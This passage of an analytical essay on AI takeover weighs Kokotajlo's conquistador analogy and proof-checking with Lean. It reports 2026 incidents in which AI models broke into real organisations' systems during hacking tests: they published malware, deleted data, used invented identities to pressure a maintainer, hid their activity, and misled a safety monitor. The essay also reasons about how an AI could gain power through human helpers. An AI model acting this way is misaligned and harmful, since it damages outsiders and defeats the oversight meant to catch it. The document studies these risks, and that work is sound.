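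Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a safe base, and knowledge of the country and of how its armies fought. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, an essay for Oxford University Press, Restall points out that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the force that besieged the capital. Most of the attackers were Nahuatl speakers who had been subjects of the Aztecs.

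Even the Spanish advantage in ships depended on local help. Cortés had scuttled his fleet on the coast, but his men had kept the cannons, masts and rigging, and a shipbuilder among them used these to make 13 small warships for the lake. Cortés needed a friendly shore to launch them from, and Texcoco, one of the three cities that ruled the empire, provided one after changing sides. Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* describes Texcoco's cooperation as essential.

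### Kokotajlo's lesson for AI

Kokotajlo was responding to a claim he had heard from other researchers that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. If that were true, a system that started in one laboratory with little money and no army would need something like godlike technology. He thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples. They had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew very little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. Their technology and strategic skill were better than their opponents', but not by much.

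Cortés was one of three cases. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor at a meeting and later took the capital. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo argues that three such successes by people from the same small region within 30 years cannot all have been luck.

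Kokotajlo doubts that equipment fully explains the conquest. He does not think 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left, although they would have known the country much better. He suggests that the Spaniards also relied on cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which they had acquired through experience.

He therefore suggests picturing an AI takeover as a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than the war between humans and robots that people often imagine. The group with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, relying on the people who obey them to put down those who do not. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, he described conquest as mainly a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. He estimates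 that 98 per cent of Cortés's army were native allies.

By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that took Tenochtitlan may have been as large as the Aztec one. This supports his view of how conquest works but makes the conquest less surprising. The case refutes the claim he was attacking, because it shows that a group can start with very little power and end up on the winning side, but it does not show that a small force can beat a large one by itself.

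### Was the advantage small?

Kokotajlo's claims that the Spaniards had only somewhat better technology and were unusually cunning are both open to challenge. A commenter on *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* quoted a professional military historian who thinks armies in the Americas were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology. On this view, any one of horses, steel or disciplined formations would probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage. The historian also considers Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean, which would make Afonso a poor example of a small advantage.

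Kokotajlo replied in his talk that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that the Aztecs came close to wiping them out several times. The defeat of June 1520 partly supports him, because troops with an overwhelming advantage should not lose half their number in one night. But horses and cannons are of little use to an army fleeing across narrow causeways in the dark.

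The evidence for Spanish cunning is weaker, because much of it comes from the conquistadors themselves. According to Luis, historians have suspected since at least 1958 that Cortés invented the battle of Otumba, his famous victory during the retreat to Tlaxcala. In a later book, summarised by HistoryNet, Restall calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was extremely lucky and merely survived a civil war among Indigenous peoples. Restall has also said that the phrase "native allies" gives the Spaniards too central a role, since in many cases local leaders recruited the Spaniards. If so, part of the diplomatic skill that Kokotajlo credits to Cortés belonged to the Tlaxcalans.

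*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, complains that he sometimes attacks views that few modern readers hold. Tlaxcalan sources are also slanted. After the war the Tlaxcalans wanted privileges from the Spanish king, so their illustrated history shows local people welcoming Cortés with turkeys. A painted map by the neighbouring Otomi shows horsemen beheading people at the same encounter.

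Kokotajlo admits that he wrote the post after reading only Wikipedia articles. He later read several history books and said his original claims were correct. But his main source on Mexico was William Prescott's history from the 1840s, and Dyck's essay is about how historians have been trying to move away from Prescott's focus on a few brave and resourceful Europeans. Kokotajlo recorded his expectations before reading Prescott, and then scored them, in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. A commenter there urged him to read Restall instead. He answered that the recommended books seemed more tendentious than Prescott, but that he planned to look at them.

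His scoring exercise also produced evidence against his own emphasis on cunning. He found that the Aztecs were very well informed about Cortés from the moment he arrived and learned from their defeats fairly quickly. He was unsure whether they had been at a disadvantage in diplomacy. They clearly lacked experience of cannons, cavalry and fighting at night, but that doesn't mean they were easy to outwit.

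### How much the epidemic explains

Matthew Barnett made the most detailed objection to the post. He argued that historians attribute the fall of the American empires mainly to Old World diseases, to which Europeans had some immunity and Indigenous Americans had none. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African states had technology no better than the Aztecs' or Incas'. Barnett attributed the delay to Africans' immunity to these diseases.

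Kokotajlo responded that even if disease had cut the Americans' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have been far stronger than the invaders, who would have faced a region 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000 times. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people may stop functioning altogether. Another commenter suggested that such a society might lose 99.9 per cent of its power, leaving the invaders with an opponent only ten times their size.

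Neither figure describes Tenochtitlan in 1521 well. The city still had tens of thousands of warriors and held out for 75 days under its new ruler, Cuauhtémoc, who resisted harder than Moctezuma had. Smallpox also killed people in Tlaxcala, including some of its leaders. Cortés had captured Moctezuma and allied with the Tlaxcalans before the epidemic began, so disease cannot explain those successes.

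Smallpox may still explain why Cortés won in the end. Macmillan's textbook *Making Historical Arguments* describes European viruses as at least as important as military technology. The blog Far Outliers (2012) reprints a passage that attributes most of the outcome to disease, disunity among native peoples and Spanish steel, and suggests that the expeditions would have been more likely to fail if any one of these had been missing. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at more than 10 per cent and possibly more than 50, which still allows for the epidemic having been decisive.

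The Spaniards did not plan the smallpox epidemic. According to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, its origin is obscure, but the disease's short incubation period makes it unlikely that it came on Cortés's own ships. At least one soldier in the army he brought back from the coast was infected, and many historians think that Narváez's expedition carried the virus. If they are right, the force that came to arrest Cortés not only reinforced his army but also brought the epidemic that helped him.

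Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He later withdrew this caveat, but it was sound. An AI system might also benefit from a crisis it had not caused, but the likelihood of that depends on the state of the world, not on the system's abilities. Barnett concluded instead that researchers should study whether AI could create pandemics. That danger would come from one strong ability, and the case for it would not depend on how skilled the conquistadors were.

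### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose only favourable examples. He points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that Spaniards conquered both. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If so, failed parties outnumbered those of Cortés and Pizarro by at least three to one.

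One of them is unusually close to Cortés's expedition, because Narváez led it. In April 1528 he landed near Tampa Bay in Florida with about 400 people and some 40 horses. He sent his ships along the coast and marched inland with about 300 men in search of a rich province called Apalachee. Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, the expedition's treasurer, later wrote that he had argued against leaving the ships, partly because they had no interpreter and did not know what country they were in.

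In Apalachee they found maize but no gold. Narváez held a local leader captive, much as Cortés had held Moctezuma, but this only made the Apalachee angrier, and they attacked repeatedly. The Spaniards fell ill and ran short of food. They ate their horses, melted down stirrups and spurs to make tools and nails, and built five crude boats in the hope of reaching Mexico. Most of the men drowned, starved or died of disease. Four who had marched inland reached Spanish territory in 1536, having survived by living among Indigenous communities, partly as traders and healers.

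Narváez had steel, horses and first-hand experience of Cortés's methods, but he had no interpreter like Malintzin and no ally like Tlaxcala. Like Burke and Wills, his men starved in a country where other people could feed themselves. The comparison with Cortés is imperfect, because Florida had no great empire whose stores and tribute Narváez could seize, and he may have been a worse commander. But it shows that Spanish equipment was not enough without local people willing to provide what the expedition lacked.

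Having helpers did not guarantee success either. Pedro de Alvarado had fought under Cortés in Mexico before he set out from Guatemala in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. He took a large Indigenous contingent from Guatemala and Nicaragua, many of them by force, but they knew no more about high mountain passes than he did. Dyck recounts that the expedition lost many lives crossing the snow-covered Andes, then found that a rival Spaniard had got there first.

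Kokotajlo could answer, with some truth, that most of these expeditions failed because they found no empire to conquer, but that makes the conquests depend even more on local conditions. The full record suggests that ignorance of the language and the country was often fatal unless someone nearby supplied the missing knowledge, though anyone who studied only Cortés and Pizarro would conclude that such ignorance hardly matters.

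### Why the Tlaxcalans helped

The Tlaxcalans had a powerful enemy and saw a chance to defeat it. This was neither foolish nor a betrayal of their nation, because nobody in the region thought of its peoples as one nation. Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Carballo adds that they expected the winners to rule as the Aztecs had, by taking tribute and leaving local government alone. Spain, however, intended to rule more directly.

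The mistake took a long time to become clear. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the 16th century and joined in further Spanish conquests. Spain's control over its former allies grew as more Spaniards arrived and later epidemics killed much of the Indigenous population. Cortés's few hundred men could not have imposed that control in 1521.

Division did not always help the invaders. The commenter who recommended Restall noted that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were more fragmented than the Aztecs and had no single capital whose fall would end the war. The Aztec empire was easier to take over because it had a strong centre and many subjects who resented it. A world with a few dominant governments and AI companies, each worried about the others, may resemble the Aztec empire more than the Maya.

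The conquest shows that a group with very uneven abilities can defeat capable opponents when they are divided and some of them supply what the group lacks. Similarly, a misaligned AI system that could not act in the physical world might get people to act for it, and they might do so willingly if it helped them against a competitor. They would not have to share its aims or even know them.

Help from others can fill only some capability gaps. Cortés could see that he needed an interpreter, warriors and food, and other people could provide them, but he had to rely on his own judgement to decide which offers of help to trust.

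The Tlaxcalans lacked the lasting control over the Spaniards that developers have over AI systems, but they had one good opportunity to stop them. In July 1520 the Spaniards were wounded, hungry and entirely dependent on Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans could have ended the expedition then, but they had more reason to fear Tenochtitlan.

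## AI proofs checked by computer

Cortés depended on people who could have abandoned him, but AI systems can get some of their help from ordinary software, which has no aims of its own and works the same way for anyone who runs it. In mathematics, proof-checking software lets an AI system that makes many mistakes produce correct proofs. The best-known example is Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

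### How Lean rejects a wrong proof

Leonardo de Moura built Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). To use it, a person or an AI system writes a theorem in Lean's notation and then a series of steps that lead to it. Each step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, basic assumptions or theorems that Lean has already accepted.

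Any two even numbers can be written as 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers. A proof that their sum is even has to name a whole number whose double is 2k + 2m, and k + m works. If an AI system offers k × m instead, doubling it gives the right total for a few values of k and m but not in general, so no series of permitted steps can complete the proof and Lean rejects it.

Lean usually reports which step failed, and the system can then change that step and try again. Failed attempts use some computing time, but they do not end up in the finished proof. A correct step is valid whether the system found it by insight or by guessing.

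Lean catches gaps that human readers let pass. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes an argument that needs n^k × 2^−n to be less than 1. If k is 3, this is true when n is 10 but false when n is 5. On paper, experts ignore the short inputs, where n is small, but a Lean proof has to deal with them separately. Some steps that Fortnow considers painfully obvious take a lot of work to write out in full. Before AI could do much of this work, the big Lean projects needed teams of volunteers.

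### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that one of the company's models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a logic problem called 3-SAT is. The problem starts with a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts for n variables, which is about a million billion for 50 variables.

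Better methods than this have long existed. But under the hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, there is some fixed number c above zero for which every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. Refuting it would require a method that eventually beats that figure however small c is.

Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and a smaller factor, it is:

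2^(n × g(n)), where g(n) = log log n / √(log n)

The fraction g(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.66 when n is 2^100 and still about 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

The method is therefore useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with this running time tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem, so nobody could confirm the result by running the method and timing it. The proof is the only evidence, and an error in it would have left the result unsupported, so a mechanical check was very valuable.

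Lean checks whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated in Lean, but people still have to check that it is the theorem they care about. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the company's paper. Szeider examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result and that its running time is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

Anthropic released its own refutation soon after OpenAI's. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports, quoting Anthropic's paper, that the company relied on AI models and "not a mechanical check" to compare the printed proof with its Lean version. Lean would have checked every step of the formal proof, but copies of one model could all miss the same mismatch between that proof and the printed one. People can catch such a mismatch once they understand the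 argument. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later.

People also need more than a Lean check to understand a proof. OpenAI described its manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis had just been disproved, agreed to help.

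### Judging research proposals

Many important tasks, such as deciding which research is worth doing, have no equivalent of Lean. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make this decision for AI safety research. A poor choice can waste months of work. Some of this research also concerns future AI systems, so nobody can yet check which choices were right.

The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. Judging by their scores, other researchers preferred the same proposal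 about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time, and the weakest did so about 41 per cent of the time.

Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would get about half of them right, so the chance level is 50 per cent. On 92 pairs, luck alone would often move the score several points either way. The standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

About 95 per cent of coin-tossers would therefore score between 40 and 60 per cent. Fable 5 scored just above this range, and every other model scored within it. Since Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, one of them might have scored above the range by luck. But Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer, and it made a similar gain in a harder version of the test. Luck is less likely to explain both gains.

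The weakest model's 41 per cent may be due to chance, but a model can also score below 50 per cent by consistently selecting for something the experts dislike. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, a bias that could have this effect. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

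The comparison with humans is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone. Discussion also helped Wason's students with their cards. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another on only 53 per cent of pairs written for the same question. An unusually perceptive model could also score badly if the ten researchers shared a mistaken view of what matters, because the score measures agreement with them.

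Models do much better at a related task that gives them feedback. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments, see the results and design more. A separate program wrote the code, so the test measured the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' results with less than half the computing, although the margin of error runs from a slight advantage to a fourfold one.

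The two tests used different models and tasks, so feedback may not explain the whole contrast. Other researchers have found the models weak at different stages of research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish, and found the main weakness at a later stage. The models chose much the same topics and methods as the researchers but seldom the same concrete plans. In blind review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the researchers' work in expected success.

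### Failing to notice a weakness

A tool for checking answers helps an AI system only if the system uses it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes an AI model that kept failing at chess endgames although it could have used a chess program to check its positions. In 2025 Toner described a similar case, in which an AI agent clicked in the wrong places and attributed the results to software bugs, which gave it no reason to click more carefully.

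These single cases don't show how common the problem is. Developers can correct such a fault once they know about it, for example by training the model to consult the chess program, but here the model did not detect the fault itself.

In mathematics, the model does not have to notice its own mistakes, because its developers can check every proof with Lean. Journal editors similarly require trial registration even from researchers who do not think they are biased.

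Telling a model about a weakness may not be enough to correct it. The instructions in the TASTE experiment warned models against focusing on how well a proposal answered the question. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that this focus still drove 42 per cent of their predictions. People can be stubborn in this way too, like the students who kept to the long route after researchers encouraged them to try something new.

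A weak check can also make matters worse, because more attempts give a model more chances to fool it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. Lean will not accept a proof of a false theorem, however many attempts the model makes, unless the software itself has a fault.

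### Which steps towards power can be checked?

An outside aid can make a capability gap irrelevant when a reliable check exists, the system uses it, and failed attempts do little harm. Some steps in gaining power over people meet these conditions, such as breaking into a computer, where an attacker can see whether it has got in. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models could find their own way into a practice company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both Astra models succeeded. A misaligned system could rehearse on a private copy of a network and fail as often as it liked. On the real network, it could still see whether an attempt had worked, but a failure might alert the defenders.

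Writing software and making money also give clear results. Scientific work is mixed, because a computer can check a calculation within seconds, but a new material or disease has to be tested in a laboratory, which takes time and usually people.

Success in dealing with people is harder to check. A system can see whether someone has sent the money it asked for, but not whether that person will stay loyal if the police question them. If its overseers say nothing, they may have noticed nothing, or they may be watching to see what it does next. A system that plans to seize power openly also has to decide when it is strong enough, without being able to test this first, and a mistake could end the attempt. These judgements resemble the ones in TASTE more than a proof in Lean, so weaknesses in making them would give people more protection than weaknesses in mathematics or programming.

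That protection matters most against a sudden, secret takeover. A gradual takeover would require fewer such judgements. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems do well at work whose results are easy to check. The systems could then gain lasting control without hiding a plan or choosing when to revolt.

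## AI models that broke into real systems

Weak judgement in a capable AI system protects people only if it keeps the system from doing harm or helps people detect it early. In 2026 several AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during hacking tests, partly because of poor judgement.

### Four cases at Anthropic

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. It gives the model a fictional story and a target machine, and the model has to break in and find secret information. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had got into the systems of three real organisations during such tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*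 (2026). In September Anthropic added a fourth case and assessed the models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that deliberately open new software in isolation to inspect it, but the model still got into one company's live database.
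- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties. It stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

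As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation and seemed to attack real targets by mistake. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models said they believed, and in September it called their behaviour misaligned. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had kept pursuing the task even when this could hurt others, which it calls recklessness.

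Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the attacks. Each model worked alone and pursued only the exercise the testers had set, so these were not attempts to gain power. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it admitted that checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the cases independently.

### Evidence that the model explained away

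Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most because the model had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. At one point it wrote that uploading its software to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then became fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

To find out whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, after about 1 per cent of its actions. Part of the difference may arise because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas nobody asked the model during the attack. But the model did address the issue unprompted, describing the results as part of the simulation after 72 per cent of its actions.

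Anthropic also restarted the session from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in around 45 per cent, the same as before. Only telling the model bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated place to upload the software in 22 per cent of reruns.

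Reminders of the rules wore off quickly. When Anthropic told the model to leave alone any system the task did not name, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent.

This differs from the weak research judgement in the TASTE experiment, where models often could not tell which proposal experts would prefer. Mythos 5 could usually recognise a real system when looking at one piece of evidence at a time, but failed to use that ability once it had committed to a plan. Medical researchers who pick out their most flattering result may be making a similar mistake, since they can know the standard and still find reasons not to apply it.

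An agent that cannot write working code will fail to break into a system, but one that wrongly thinks it has permission will carry on when it should stop. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better judgement would probably have prevented some of the harm in these cases.

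The research model was the one that stopped its attack, but it may have done so by chance. When Anthropic reran parts of its session, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of a misconfigured test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct, and it may behave differently on the real internet.

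### Good at hacking, poor at freelance work

The same model can be excellent at breaking into networks and poor at ordinary paid work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, broke into the hardest practice company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. The test measures whether a model can plan and complete an entire attack without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished.

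*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 11 completed runs, at a median cost of $429 per run. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. If the model's true success rate were 76 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 11 times out of 11. The result is therefore good evidence that the model gets into this network at least three times in four, though it doesn't prove that the model would always succeed.

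Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A configuration error gave the model more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users, so the model had less to search but fewer ways in. The lack of a planted weakness and of internet access made the task harder. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

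The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, measures how often people judge AI agents' work on freelance projects that clients had paid for to be at least as good as a human professional's. GPT-6 Astra met this standard on about 21 per cent of projects, according to the comparison table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic competes with OpenAI and published the table to promote its own model, but the table also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21 per cent.

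The two percentages can't be compared directly. AISI ran the model repeatedly against one network, while the index covers many projects, each held to a professional standard. A model could also fail a project with useful work that was only slightly worse than a professional's. Still, someone who knew only the freelance score might have wrongly guessed that GPT-6 Astra was too unreliable to carry out a long attack alone.

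One reason may be that an attacker needs only one of many attempts to work, as long as nobody responds to the failures. A freelancer has to get every important part of a project right, and the client may care about things that are hard to check by computer. A model's unreliability therefore protects people more where each failure has serious consequences or where somebody has to approve the result.

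The gap in freelance work is also closing fast. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met the standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 per cent.

### Do clumsy systems get caught?

A system with little sense of how people will react to its actions might expose itself before it could do serious harm. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might know something about a case, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

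The tip was recorded as spam in the site's records and never reached detectives. The police did not know that an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the department complained that nobody had informed it for months.

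Marking the tip as spam kept it from wasting detectives' time but did not reveal that it came from a model. People also send spam and false tips, so this one gave the police no reason to suspect an AI company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude sent sensitive forms through real websites or bypassed data restrictions. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and considers them much less serious than the break-ins.

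The break-ins were hard to notice, even though the models made no effort to hide. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious software within an hour, but Anthropic found the first three cases only by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed a fourth case from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months because nobody was looking in the right place. Anthropic came across it in August while gathering records for METR, then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

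A weakness in a model's judgement can even mislead the system meant to catch it. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The program would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. It would have caught the other attacks Anthropic studied closely. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

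Another incident in July is the best evidence that clumsy systems do get caught. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security team then noticed unusual data leaving its systems and shut down all the runs within an hour.

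AISI has found no real harm from these attempts. The maintainer's refusal fits the view that AI systems have more trouble with people than with software, though one sceptical maintainer is weak evidence. The activity went on for up to three days before the alarm, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's finding that its models did not conceal anything covers only its own four cases, so relying on AI models to be open about what they do would be a mistake.

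A model's clumsiness therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on who is watching. A maintainer who reads new code carefully can stop a clumsy attempt, but records don't help if nobody reads them. AISI's practice network had no defenders to notice a noisy attack, and AISI says its simulated networks, called cyber ranges, have also lacked penalties for setting off alerts. Success on them does not show that a model could stay hidden.

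### Damage and dominance

A model can damage others in minutes, but dominance requires lasting control. Opus 4.7 damaged a company by copying and deleting its data, but it gained no continuing control over the company. Neither did any of the other models gain lasting control.

An AI model's poor judgement protects people less from damage than from dominance. To do damage, Mythos 5 had to get into other people's systems and keep going, and its habit of explaining away warnings made that more likely. To gain dominance, a system would have to hold on to its gains while people tried to take them back. That would require detecting when it was at risk of discovery and when to wait, and a model that treats every warning as part of a game would probably do this badly.

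The incidents support that second idea only weakly, because these models were trying to complete an exercise, not to rule anyone. Mythos 5's attack ended because its session ran out of time while it was preparing another malicious package. Its failure to gain lasting control is therefore weak evidence about whether poor judgement would have stopped a system that was trying to gain it.

In the AISI incident, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. This comes a little closer to lasting influence, because what the first agent built outlasted its own run without developers passing it on. It was still far from control over people, and AISI and the website's owners removed what the agent had left behind.

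People could also still withdraw the models' access. AISI switched off internal access to its most capable models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Both steps worked, but they came after the damage, and the models did not try to prevent them.

A model that aims to stay within its task will cause less damage if it can recognise when it has left the exercise, but the same skill would make a misaligned, power-seeking system harder to catch. Reckless models are already harming outsiders, so developers have good reason to improve their models' judgement, but they cannot then count on poor judgement to expose a misaligned system.

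## How far one weak ability limits the whole

Claude Mythos 5 was good enough at hacking to get into other people's systems, but it explained away the evidence that those systems were real. How much a weakness like this reduces overall power depends on how abilities combine.

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 essay, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined AI systems with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. He supposed that three very different systems, scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5), would take equal effort to build, and he multiplied each system's scores to get its power. Two other simple rules are to add the scores or count only the lowest.

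| Scores | Added | Multiplied | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 45 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 110 | 2,500 | 5 |

Adding or multiplying the scores makes the specialist the most powerful system, but counting only the lowest score puts the balanced system first. Two people can therefore agree about what an AI system is bad at and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

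Adding ability scores makes sense when one ability can make up for another. For example, *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* suggests that the first chess program to beat the best humans probably had worse intuition than they did, and won because it could search through so many moves. Multiplying the scores makes sense when every part of a job has to go reasonably well. Counting only the lowest score makes sense when strength in one ability does nothing to offset weakness in another.

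Economists call the multiplying rule an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb use it in *O-Ring Automation* to study what happens when machines take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker then has more time for the remaining tasks, so the value of automating one task depends on what happens to the others.

When abilities are multiplied together, one weak ability can greatly reduce a system's power. If one of the specialist's low scores fell from 5 to 2, its power would drop to 1,000, no better than the balanced system's. A score of zero would leave it with no power at all. The specialist's advantage also depends on Armstrong's assumption about effort. If the effort that builds the specialist could instead build a system with 14 in everything, that system would be more powerful, at 2,744. Armstrong was showing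 that building a specialist could be the better use of effort, and he did not try to measure how much effort real abilities take.

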